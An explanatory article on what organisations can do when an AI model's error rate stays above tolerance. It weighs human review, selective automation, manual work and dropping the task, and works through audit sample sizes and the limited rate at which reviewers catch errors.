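# When AI error rates stay above tolerance: deciding whether to keep human review or stop automating a task

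## What are the choices when a model keeps making too many errors?

Organisations use AI models for a growing share of routine desk work, such as summarising case files, drafting replies to patients and deciding whether an insurance claim meets the terms of a policy. If a model makes too many errors for the work and nobody can find a way to reduce them further, the organisation has to pay people to check the output, possibly for years, narrow what the model does, or have people do the task again.

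The model error rate, p, is the share of the model's raw outputs that contain an error the task's owner would not accept. The tolerance, T, is the highest acceptable error rate in the finished work that people use. A model with p above T may still be useful if a later step removes enough of the errors before the work is used.

An organisation has to decide what counts as an error and how much risk of error to tolerate. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, leave the first decision to the organisation's own experts, who judge the model's answers by the standard they apply to their own work. By that standard, an answer about a financial report is wrong if it uses a figure from the wrong year, even if the rest is fluent. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI risk framework, defines risk tolerance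 as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It prescribes no level but notes that law and regulation can influence one.

Many projects begin with p above T. The usual remedies are to rewrite the prompt (the instructions the model receives), train the model further on examples of the task, or switch to a better model. The decision is harder when p stays above T after all of these. The Washington Post came close to this situation in 2025 with a tool that wrote personalised news podcasts. In three rounds of internal tests, staff judged between 68% and 84% of the scripts unfit to publish, according to *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025), a report for the news site Semafor. The testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt, so those figures probably overstate p, but correcting for this seems unlikely to bring them near a newspaper's tolerance. The internal review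 concluded that more small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much without adding risk.

People make errors too. The manual error rate, h, is the share of outputs that are wrong when people do the task without AI. NIST advises comparing any system meant to replace or augment human work with a baseline of this kind. An organisation may have good reasons to demand fewer errors from the model than its own staff make, but if it sets the tolerance, T, below h, going back to manual work would exceed the tolerance too.

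### The options

An organisation in this position has six ways to handle the task, and can use different ones for different parts of it.

With **unreviewed use**, the model's output goes straight to whoever needs it, so the error rate of the finished work is p. The Post chose this option. Its product team recommended releasing the tool with a label describing it as a work in progress that could generate errors, and planned to fix the remaining problems along the way. If p is above T, an organisation that settles on unreviewed use has in effect raised T. That is reasonable for some tasks. Cook's *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* gives image generation as an example, because a bad image usually does little harm and is easy to spot.

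Under **full review**, a person checks every output before anyone uses it. The UK Home Office did this in 2024 when it piloted a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), technical specialists read every summary, withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and sent those cases through the ordinary process. Officials who had the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than officials in a comparison group, a saving of 32%. That figure leaves out the specialists' reading time, which an office that adopted full review permanently would have to keep paying for.

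**Selective automation** uses a rule fixed in advance to leave some cases to the model and send the rest to people. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones.

**A person does the work and AI checks it afterwards.** At Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, a language model reads the clinician's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red reserved for critical concerns (NPR, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*). *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinicians and 9,347 analysed patient visits. Expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses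 and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. Treatment failed in 2.2% of these clinicians' patients and 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The arrangement limits the damage a bad model can do, because its errors reach the patient only if a clinician acts on them. It also limits the benefit, because an alert improves nothing if the clinician ignores it. Reviewers rated about 92% of 1,000 pieces of advice attached to red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about a fifth of these cases and disregarded it in nearly a quarter. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, so any gain has to come from better work rather than saved time.

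One choice is to return to **manual work**, with people doing the task as they did before. According to Fortune (2026), Starbucks scrapped an app that counted milk, syrups and other stock after nine months, following reports of inaccuracies. In an internal memo quoted in The Next Web's *Starbucks pulls its AI inventory tool nine months in*, the company told staff to count those items the same way as the rest of the inventory. NIST's *Manage*, a companion guide to the risk framework, warns that AI may not be the right solution for a given task and suggests that organisations establish a process for considering manual and semi-automated methods. Cho and Sun's statistical procedure also falls back on manual work, sending every task to an expert if no rule for releasing the model's answers passes their test.

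**Not doing the task** is an option that is easy to overlook, because most discussions assume that people were already doing the work before the model existed. Some work exists only because a model made it cheap. The Post could hardly have paid journalists to write a separate podcast for each listener, so its realistic alternative was to offer no personalised podcast. One of its editors argued for this in internal messages that Tani quotes.

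A single company can mix these arrangements. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, partly to reprogram AI tools that were not working well. Ford also uses more than 1,000 AI cameras across 33 plants to inspect hose and electrical connections and alert operators to faults. So a poor result with AI on one task is weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

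### Why "a human checks it" does not settle the matter

Full review is the option most people choose first. Whether it works for a given error rate p depends on the catch rate, d, which is the share of the model's errors that a reviewer finds and corrects. The errors a reviewer misses stay in the finished work. If the corrections are sound, the escaped error rate, which is the share of finished outputs still wrong after review, is p × (1 − d).

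Reviewers can miss many errors. In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, four of which contained planted errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, a catch rate of around 25% to 35%. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe, yet Medical Economics reported that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. The simulation was small and used invented patients, and doctors might take more care with real ones, but it shows that a reviewer's approval does not establish that d is high.

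Checking also takes time, and can take more time than automation was supposed to save. Review time, V, is the minutes needed to check one output. Repair time, R, is the minutes needed to correct a wrong one, and manual time, H, is the minutes needed to do the task by hand. A reviewer who has to read the source documents to judge a draft has already done much of the work counted in H.

Dartmouth researchers compared AI drafts with doctors' real replies in 146,000 patient conversations and warned that editing a draft may take longer than writing the message (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026). They measured how much text a doctor would have to change, but not yet how long the changes take. Tim Burdick, a physician on the team, guesses that drafts help substantially only when doctors edit less than 30% of the content. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*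 (2025), which timed other kinds of work, found that people who handed a whole task to AI took 17.7% longer than people who worked without it, while those who used AI for single steps were 24.3% faster. The slower group spent extra time checking and correcting, but it also had less expertise in the task, so checking accounts for only part of the gap.

Reducing the cost of automating a task does not reduce the cost of checking the result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, treats the two costs as separate hurdles. Computing power drives the cost of automation, while scarce expert time and experience limit verification. A second model could do the checking, as one already does in many workflows, but Catalini warns in Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that two systems with the same assumptions can reinforce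 the same errors and create a false sense of confidence. The share of errors a checking model catches therefore needs to be measured, just as it does for a human reviewer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that regulators should write oversight rules that require a detection rate instead of the presence of a person.

### A running example

In this invented example, an office writes 10,000 claim decisions a month. Its staff can write the decisions themselves or review drafts written by a model.

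| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Model error rate | 8% |
| T | Tolerance | 1% |
| h | Manual error rate | 0.8% |
| d | Catch rate of a reviewer | 75% |
| V | Review time per draft | 5 minutes |
| R | Repair time per wrong draft | 12 minutes |
| H | Manual time per decision | 12 minutes |
| c | Cost of an escaped error, in minutes of work | no fixed value |

By hand, the office spends 2,000 hours a month and issues 80 wrong decisions, which is within its tolerance of 100. If it sent out the model's drafts unread, it would issue 800 wrong decisions. R equals H because a reviewer who finds a wrong draft discards it and writes the decision from scratch. For simplicity, we assume throughout that redone drafts are always correct and that the model costs nothing to run. Both assumptions favour the model, so a real office should expect somewhat worse results from review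 than in this example.

The quantity c is the loss from one uncaught error to whoever bears it, which may be the office, the claimant or someone else. It is expressed in minutes of work so it can be added to V, R and H. If a wrong decision led only to an hour of extra correspondence, c would be 60. If it left a family without money for a month, c would be far higher and much harder to estimate. Because of this difficulty, it is often more useful to find a break-even point, the value of a quantity at which two ways of working have the same total in minutes, and then judge which side of it the real value is likely to fall on.

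### Three tests

Whether the office should keep paying for review turns on three questions.

1. **Does review reach the tolerance?** The escaped error rate, p × (1 − d), must be no higher than T.
2. **Does it cost less than manual work?** The office pays V for every draft, R for every error that a reviewer catches and c for every error that escapes. Manual work costs H for every decision, plus c for every error that staff make themselves.
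3. **Is it permitted?** Law, professional rules or a contract may require a person to make the decision, or may demand evidence of accuracy before the office uses the model at all.

Success on one test does not make up for failure on another. In the example, a reviewer who catches 75% of the errors leaves 2% of decisions wrong, which is twice the tolerance however many hours the model saves. The office would have to raise the share of errors the reviewer catches (d), lower the model's error rate (p), restrict the model to easier cases, or openly accept a higher tolerance (T).

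Permission to use an AI tool can remain in dispute after a pilot reports a time saving, as with the Home Office tool. A legal opinion described by EIN, an immigration law information service, cited the 9% of summaries that were inaccurate and argued that the department may have a heightened duty to investigate how well its AI tools perform before using them in asylum cases. It also objected that applicants do not see the tools' output. In a ministerial answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the government said that the summarisation tool only assists caseworkers and that they cannot use it to decide a claim.

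## How is a tolerance set, and how can one show that a model misses it?

The office in the running example tolerates wrong decisions in 1% of claims. An organisation can derive such a figure from what errors cost, how often people make them on the same task, or a binding rule or contract.

### Where the number comes from

An organisation can set T by estimating the harm a wrong output does and the work needed to prevent it. The more harm an error does, the lower T should be. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example in which an uncaught error takes ten hours to undo, and checking is worthwhile whenever the model is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. This method works well for errors with a clear monetary cost, such as a duplicate payment. It works less well for benefit claims, because someone has to estimate the harm of a month without income, and reasonable estimates could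 differ tenfold.

To set T from the manual error rate, h, the organisation has to decide which people to compare the model with. An office could choose its typical clerk on a busy day or a good clerk with enough time. Britain faced a similar choice with self-driving vehicles, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for them to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that this is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. The consultation was due to end on 9 September 2026 and the final principles to go to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

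The baseline also has to come from the same task. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) cites human error rates of 3–6% for general X-ray examinations but 10–14% for judging knee osteoarthritis. An office that has never audited its manual work does not know its own human error rate, h.

An outside rule can also set T. For the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food aid scheme, Congress set a threshold of 6% for payment errors. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) says that states with error rates at or above the threshold will have to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of benefits, in most cases from as early as October 2027. With such a rule, the organisation doesn't have to choose a number, but the number means little without a definition of error. A contract that requires "99% accuracy"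 without defining its terms has therefore not yet set a tolerance. In SNAP, the error rate measures misspent money, adding overpayments and underpayments together, and USDA leaves out any error at or below a set amount.

### Should AI meet a stricter standard than people?

Many people think AI should make fewer errors than humans doing the same task. After an AI tool for grading knee X-rays misclassified its first patient at a Copenhagen hospital, Lenskjold's team polled radiology staff at a morning meeting. On average, the 44 respondents would accept an error rate of 11.3% from human readers but only 6.8% from AI. An earlier test had put the tool's error rate at 13%, which is within the range for human readers on the same task, so the staff's own colleagues would probably exceed the limit set for AI. The poll was small, covered one department and always asked about human error before AI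 error.

Larger surveys have had similar results. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) sent questionnaires to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden, but only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied. One scenario described a nurse who correctly refers 84 of every 100 chest pain emergencies. Physicians wanted AI to refer 95, and the public wanted all 100. Both groups also wanted fewer needless referrals. The nurse referred 66 of every 100 patients who did not need it, and they wanted AI to refer 50. These demands conflict, since a system can avoid missing anyone by referring everyone, as Arvidsson points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*.

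The accuracy that specialists demand of AI depends on how it is used. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 80.1% wanted AI that supports diagnosis to beat the average specialist, and 64.1% wanted the same for screening. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, found that 52% of 122 Australian dermatologists wanted diagnostic AI to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist. About 38% wanted that level of accuracy when other health workers used AI to screen for melanoma.

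Patients do not always share this view. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026) asked 181 people, most of whom had macular disease, to rank ways of reading retinal scans. The error rate and the presence of a second reader each accounted for about a third of their preferences. Whether the first reader was a person or AI accounted for about a tenth. The participants were volunteers, and more than half of those who started the survey did not finish it, so the result may not hold for patients in general.

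Some of the preference for human involvement has little to do with accuracy. Job applicants in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) chose between hiring systems with different error rates. They were more likely to choose a system with human involvement than AI alone, by 28.5 percentage points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. If applicants cared only about errors, this gap should have grown as errors became more common. An organisation that lowers T to win over such applicants may spend a great deal on accuracy and still not satisfy them.

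There are good arguments for a stricter standard. One model can repeat a mistake across thousands of cases before anyone notices, while a clerk's mistake affects only that clerk's cases. Lenskjold and colleagues add that a medical model is usually locked after approval and cannot learn from its errors as a new colleague would. The type of error matters too. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants gave average ratings of 95.0 to a flawless AI, 66.2 to one that missed people who were hard to see, and 53.0 to one that missed people any human would have spotted. They may have been marking down clumsy errors, but an easy miss is also a reason to expect the system to fail in other unexpected places.

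The argument against a stricter limit for models than for people is that it can keep the worse method in use. If people are wrong in 11% of cases and a model in 8%, a limit of 6.8% that applies only to the model rules out the model even though it makes fewer errors. The introduction to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026) argues that even modest accuracy can help by easing workloads and widening access to care. The British government rejected a standard above "careful and competent" partly because nobody had defined one that could be measured, and partly because it expected a higher standard to delay the safety benefits.

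Strictness seems most justified when the organisation can name the kind of error it is worried about, such as a repeated error or one that later steps will not catch. It can then set a limit on that kind of error. Halving the overall tolerance is a poor substitute, because the model could meet it by reducing only its harmless errors.

### Why one average can mislead

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared how well AI services and radiologists found bleeding inside the skull on the same head scans. The AI services missed 4.09% of the bleeds and raised a false alarm on 12.65% of the scans without one. The radiologists, who could see the AI's results, missed 1.09% and raised false alarms on 0.17%. Overall, the AI was wrong on 9.9% of scans, but about 87% of those errors were false alarms. A different tool with the same overall error rate could be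 much more dangerous if far more of its errors were missed bleeds.

One remedy is to weight errors by severity. The claims office could count a wrongly refused claim as ten errors and a wrong reference number as one. SNAP does something similar by counting dollars instead of cases. The weights are hard to justify, though, and they allow an improvement for one group to offset harm to another.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the vehicle safety specialist Phil Koopman illustrates this with an imaginary switch to driverless cars. Annual US road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a car that ran a red light. He concludes that a system should meet several limits at once, including one on added risk to any identifiable group. The office could, for example, set limits of 1% for wrong decisions overall and 0.1%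 for wrongful refusals. Separate limits are safer when different errors harm different people.

Errors can also cluster in one type of case. Suppose a much better model gets 0.5% of 9,500 ordinary claims wrong and 10% of the 500 claims that involve foreign documents. It makes about 98 wrong decisions a month, just within the tolerance of 100, but more than half of them affect the 5% of claimants whose claims involve foreign documents.

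According to the software company Prove AI, a model that misreads the tax field on one supplier's layout probably misreads it on every invoice from that supplier. If an auditor finds three bad invoices in a sample of 200, the average error rate is 1.5%, but the rate could be near 100% for one supplier and near zero for the rest. Checking that supplier's invoices would test this faster than drawing a bigger random sample. People's errors can cluster too, for instance when a whole team misreads the same rule, so the error rate for manual work needs the same breakdown.

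### When manual work misses the tolerance too

The national SNAP payment error rate for the 2025 fiscal year was 10.62%, above the 6% threshold. Nebraska recorded 5.9% and was one of ten states below the threshold, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025*. A state that tried an AI model for this work and returned to its previous methods because the model made too many errors would in most cases still be over 6%.

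The claims office would be in this position if an audit found that h was 1.5% instead of 0.8%. Going back to manual work would then produce 150 wrong decisions a month, 50 more than the office tolerates, so it would have to change something else.

- **The tolerance.** The office can raise T to a level that people can reach, and say so openly. This is reasonable if the old figure was a guess, but much less so if it came from the harm that errors do.
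- **The process.** USDA requires states at or above 6% to submit a plan that addresses the root causes of their errors. Some are adding AI instead of removing it. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in tools that analyse cases and flag possible problems.
- **The task.** APHSA's *10 Things to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), from an association of public welfare agencies, attributes most errors to complex eligibility and reporting rules, not fraud. Simpler rules would leave less to get wrong, although a state agency cannot rewrite federal law.

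An error rate can also fall for bad reasons. A financial executive quoted by Blake warns that stricter checks on applicants could save states money by making benefits harder to get, even for people who qualify. An audit limited to payments would not count an eligible family that gave up applying.

Until one of these changes works, the office cannot use the tolerance to choose between the model and the staff, because both miss it. The office can still compare their error rates. Reviewed drafts with 2% errors would be worse than manual work at 1.5%, but a better reviewer could bring the rate for reviewed drafts below 1.5%.

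### Designing the audit

To compare manual work with the AI workflow, the office should assign incoming claims to them at random, because staff might otherwise give the model the easy cases. Both workflows run to the end, including any review. Auditors then check a random sample of finished decisions from each against the source documents, without knowing which workflow produced them. Lijo recommends a blind audit of both workflows for any study of time saved.

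Auditing some of the model's raw drafts also helps. If the office looks only at finished work and finds 2% errors, it cannot tell whether the model is poor or the reviewers are careless, and those problems need different remedies.

The same auditors should judge both the AI's work and the human work it is compared with. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* describes two evaluations of AI-written X-ray reports. Tu and colleagues found 0.25 to 0.29 clinical errors per AI report and considered this comparable to human rates from an earlier study, but different radiologists had counted the errors in that study. Tanno and colleagues had the same radiologists assess AI and human reports blind, and found 0.29 clinically significant errors per AI report against 0.10 per human one. The two teams tested different models, so comparing their results doesn't isolate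 the effect of changing auditors, but it shows how much a conclusion can depend on a human error rate taken from another study.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they find only three quarters of the errors, a true error rate of 8% will look like 6%. In SNAP, state agencies review a sample of cases and USDA then re-reviews some of them. An office can do the same on a small scale, and can slip in outputs with known errors to see how many its auditors find.

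### How many outputs to audit

A sample gives only an estimate of the true error rate, p. A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to express the uncertainty. It is a range calculated so that, if the sampling were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting ranges would contain p.

A small sample is enough to show a large shortfall. If the office audits 100 drafts and finds 8 errors, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 15%, well above the 1% tolerance. Even 4 errors would be strong evidence, since a model with a true rate of 1% would make 4 or more in fewer than 2% of such samples. A model with a true rate of 8% would make 4 or more in about 96% of them.

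The closer the error rate is to the tolerance, the larger the audit needed to show a miss. Suppose review has brought the error rate of finished decisions down to 2%. The office could audit 900 of them and conclude that the tolerance is missed if it finds 15 or more errors. This would detect the miss about 79% of the time.

The simplest way to show that a model *meets* the tolerance is the zero-failure rule. If the true error rate p were 1%, the chance of n correct outputs in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 audited outputs without an error show, at 95% confidence, that p is at most 1%. For other tolerances, the number needed is roughly 3/T. In Lijo's example, a limit of 0.85% requires 352 clean drafts, and a limit of 0.1% on wrongful refusals would require 2,995. In his own experiment, the model made no natural errors in 140 financial briefs, which shows only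 that its error rate is below 2.1% at the same confidence level.

A model can meet the tolerance and still be likely to fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.9% has only about a 7% chance of producing 299 outputs without an error. The office's own staff, with an error rate of 0.8%, would pass 9% of the time. A fairer test uses a larger sample and allows some errors. If it allows at most 12 errors in 2,000 outputs, a model with an error rate of exactly 1% still passes less than 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.5% has a good chance of passing.

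| True error rate | Chance of passing: 299 outputs, no errors | Chance of passing: 2,000 outputs, up to 12 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 79% |
| 0.8% | 9% | 19% |
| 0.9% | 7% | 9% |
| 1.0% | 5% | 4% |
| 2.0% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Even the larger test usually fails a model with a true error rate of 0.9%. To pass such a model four times out of five, while giving a model at 1% only a 5% chance of passing, the office would have to audit about 59,000 outputs, which is nearly six months of work. Few offices will do that, so in practice a model needs a true error rate well below T before an audit of manageable size can show that it qualifies.

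A model can fail the zero-failure test and still meet the tolerance, T. For example, one error in 299 outputs gives an interval for the error rate from almost zero to about 1.8%, so the true rate could be above or below T. Showing that the model misses the tolerance requires the whole interval to lie above T.

SNAP ties financial penalties to error-rate estimates that are not much more precise. Each state reviews about 1,000 cases a year. States with error rates from 6% up to 8% fall into the first penalty band, according to *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) from Brookings, a Washington think tank. A separate Brookings analysis found that the confidence intervals for these rates are wider than most of the bands. Nebraska's estimated rate of 5.9% spares it a penalty but is weak evidence that its true rate is below 6%.

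These sample sizes are all valid only if errors occur independently. If errors cluster by supplier, clerk or type of claim, the office learns less from the sample than it would from the same number of independent cases. Lijo simulated a study of 16 workers with 15 tasks each, in which the AI's effect differed between workers. An interval that ignored these differences contained the true value 88% of the time instead of the intended 95%. A method that left out one worker at a time restored the 95%. In practice, the claims office can sample each important type of claim separately. A random sample of 299 would include only about 15 claims with foreign documents, far too few to judge the error rate for that type.

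### Is the shortfall here to stay?

An audit that finds p above T covers only one sample of one month's cases, run with one prompt. Before the office plans around a permanent shortfall, it should look for a temporary or fixable cause.

Bad luck is the easiest to rule out. The office draws a second random sample and audits it the same way. If the true rate were 1%, two separate samples of 100 would both contain 4 or more errors about once in 3,000 tries.

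A change in the mix of cases can raise the average error rate even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose the model gets 2% of simple claims and 20% of complex ones wrong. If a tenth of the claims are complex, p is 3.8%, and if a third are, it is 8%. The office can detect this by tracking errors for each type of claim and by retesting the model on a fixed set of old claims with settled answers. If the model does worse on new claims but not on the old set, the cases have probably changed. If it does worse on the old set too, a change to the model or the prompt is the more likely cause, and the errors may start on the date of an update.

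A poor prompt tends to produce errors that share a cause. Prove AI's example is a prompt that mishandles multi-page invoices and so probably gets all of them wrong. Auditors should therefore record why each output was wrong. If half the errors come from one misread field, there is still something to fix. If the errors have many causes, and several careful rewrites and a different model have barely changed the rate, a better prompt is unlikely to bring it from 8% to 1%.

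Each new prompt needs to be tested on fresh drafts, because an office that tries ten prompts on the same 100 drafts and keeps the best will partly be selecting for luck. Lijo works out a similar case, in which a model is right 80% of the time on every type of task. If a tester tries each type ten times and labels it reliable when nine or more drafts are correct, 37.6% of the types will pass with a measured accuracy of 93%, but their accuracy on new drafts will still be 80%.

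## Can human review bring errors down to the tolerance?

Review brings a model's errors down to the tolerance only if p × (1 − d) is no more than T, so the catch rate d must be at least 1 − T/p. For the claims office, that is 1 − 1%/8%, or 87.5%. The model writes 800 wrong drafts a month, so reviewers have to catch at least 700 of them. The office's five-minute review catches only 75%, or 600.

The worse the model, the better the reviewer has to be. If the tolerance is 1% and the model gets 2% of drafts wrong, the reviewer has to catch half the errors. At 4% the reviewer has to catch 75%, and at 20%, 95%. For a reviewer who catches a fraction d of the errors, the model's error rate p can be no higher than T/(1 − d), where T is the tolerance. With a 1% tolerance, that limit is 4% for a reviewer who catches 75%.

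### What more time buys

A reviewer who reads for longer should find more errors. To estimate how many more, Lijo borrows a formula from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects:

d = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

V is the review time and κ is the mean time a reviewer takes to find an existing error. The formula assumes that a reviewer who has not yet found the error is as likely to find it in the next minute as in any earlier one. The chance of still missing it therefore shrinks by the same proportion every minute.

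The office's reviewers catch 75% of errors in five minutes, so e^(−5/κ) is 0.25 and κ is about 3.6 minutes. Each extra 2.5 minutes of review therefore halves the number of errors they miss.

| Review time per draft | Catch rate | Wrong decisions issued per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | 50% | 400 |
| 5 minutes | 75% | 200 |
| 7.5 minutes | 87.5% | 100 |
| 10 minutes | 93.75% | 50 |

On this estimate the office can meet its tolerance if it lengthens each review to 7.5 minutes, which adds about 417 hours of reading a month.

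The curve is idealised. Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters and that repaired drafts are sound. The formula also implies that a reviewer with enough time would find any error, which is the most doubtful assumption. If reviewers do not know about a rule change that causes 15% of the errors, they cannot catch more than 85% of errors however long they read.

An office can check for such a ceiling by giving comparable drafts to two groups of reviewers, one with five minutes per draft and the other with ten. The curve predicts catch rates of 75% and 93.75%. If the ten-minute group catches only 80% of errors, more time will not raise the rate to 87.5%, and the office should look at what the reviewers don't know or can't see.

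### A second reviewer

Suppose two people each review every draft for five minutes, and each catches 75% of the errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the errors, so together they catch 93.75%. The curve gives the same figure for one person who reads for ten minutes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models repeated rounds of checking in the same way and explicitly assumes that detection in each round is independent of the others.

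Reviewers seldom miss errors independently, because some errors are harder to spot than others. If half the errors are obvious and every reviewer finds them, but each reviewer finds only half of the subtle ones, then each catches 75% of all errors. Two reviewers together catch 87.5%, which leaves the office no margin. If three quarters of the errors are obvious and nobody on the staff can recognise the rest, a second reviewer catches no additional errors.

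AI checkers show this kind of overlap too. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

Two reviewers therefore catch more errors than one slow reviewer only if they tend to miss different things. The office could have one person check dates and amounts against the file and another check how the draft applies the rules. The second person should not see the first one's marks, since people tend to read a draft less carefully when a colleague has already approved it.

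### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The 75% in the example is generous compared with published experiments. The simulation of patient messages mentioned earlier, by Biro and colleagues (2025), comes closest to ordinary office review because the doctors edited AI drafts before sending them. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the 20 doctors, from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington, missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average, yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

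Medical Economics lists the four flaws: a misspelt medication name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) mistaken for a stomach bug. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the flawed drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited a flawed draft without fixing the error. An office therefore can't use how often its reviewers edit drafts to judge how many errors they catch.

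If reviewers caught a third of the model's errors, 5.3% of the decisions the claims office issued would still be wrong. At that catch rate, the office could meet the 1% tolerance only if the model's own error rate were 1.5% or lower.

Other experiments test automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately added errors to the suggestions for three cases. These doctors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, they were right in about 62% of those.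 All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output.

People also miss many errors in work written without AI. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, three test papers with nine major errors each. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one of 79 reviews at a machine learning conference identified an inserted flaw. According to the slides in NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), the researchers made three variants of one paper, each with a major error in a claimed key contribution. The slides also caution that the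 result may not generalise.

Peer reviewers judge whether a paper deserves publication and do not normally verify every line, so their catch rates are probably lower than a clerk with a case file could achieve. Many errors in a claim decision are easier to confirm, because the correct date or amount is in the file. But none of these experiments found a catch rate anywhere near 87.5%, so an office that relies on such a rate needs its own evidence for it.

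### Why do reviewers miss errors?

**Plausible errors.** Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that people tend to judge text as true if it is easy to read, and that language models write fluently whether or not the content is accurate. The reply about the sick child in Biro's experiment gave generic advice on stomach viruses, which would have been reasonable for a child who had one. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements, even though an omission leaves no wrong word on the page. That comparison is rough because there were only four flawed drafts.

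**When errors are rare**, reviewers check less and miss a larger share of them. Biro's team suspected that the doctors in their experiment relaxed because most of the drafts were fine. The catch rate can therefore fall when the model improves. Suppose a new version halves the office's model error rate to 4%. The required catch rate drops to 75%, which the reviewers already achieve. But if they relax and catch only 60%, 1.6% of the office's decisions will still be wrong.

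Lijo produced a similar effect in an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs against company filings. When he told it that the drafting model erred at a tenth of its true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment involved no people, but it isolates the effect of a false belief about p.

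**Fatigue.** People become less attentive as they monitor for occasional errors, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A full-time reviewer at the claims office would read about 90 drafts in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, and about seven of them would be wrong. Biro's doctors read only 18 drafts each, so their catch rate may overstate what people manage after months of the same work. An office should measure its reviewers' catch rates late in the day as well as early.

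**Time pressure.** The clearest field evidence comes from patent offices. Research that Naito cites found that when a promotion gives examiners fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Rising volume also leaves a fixed staff less time for each case. If the claims office received 12,500 claims a month and hired nobody, review time per claim would fall from five minutes to four. At four minutes, the curve gives a catch rate of 67%, so about 330 wrong decisions would go out each month instead of 200.

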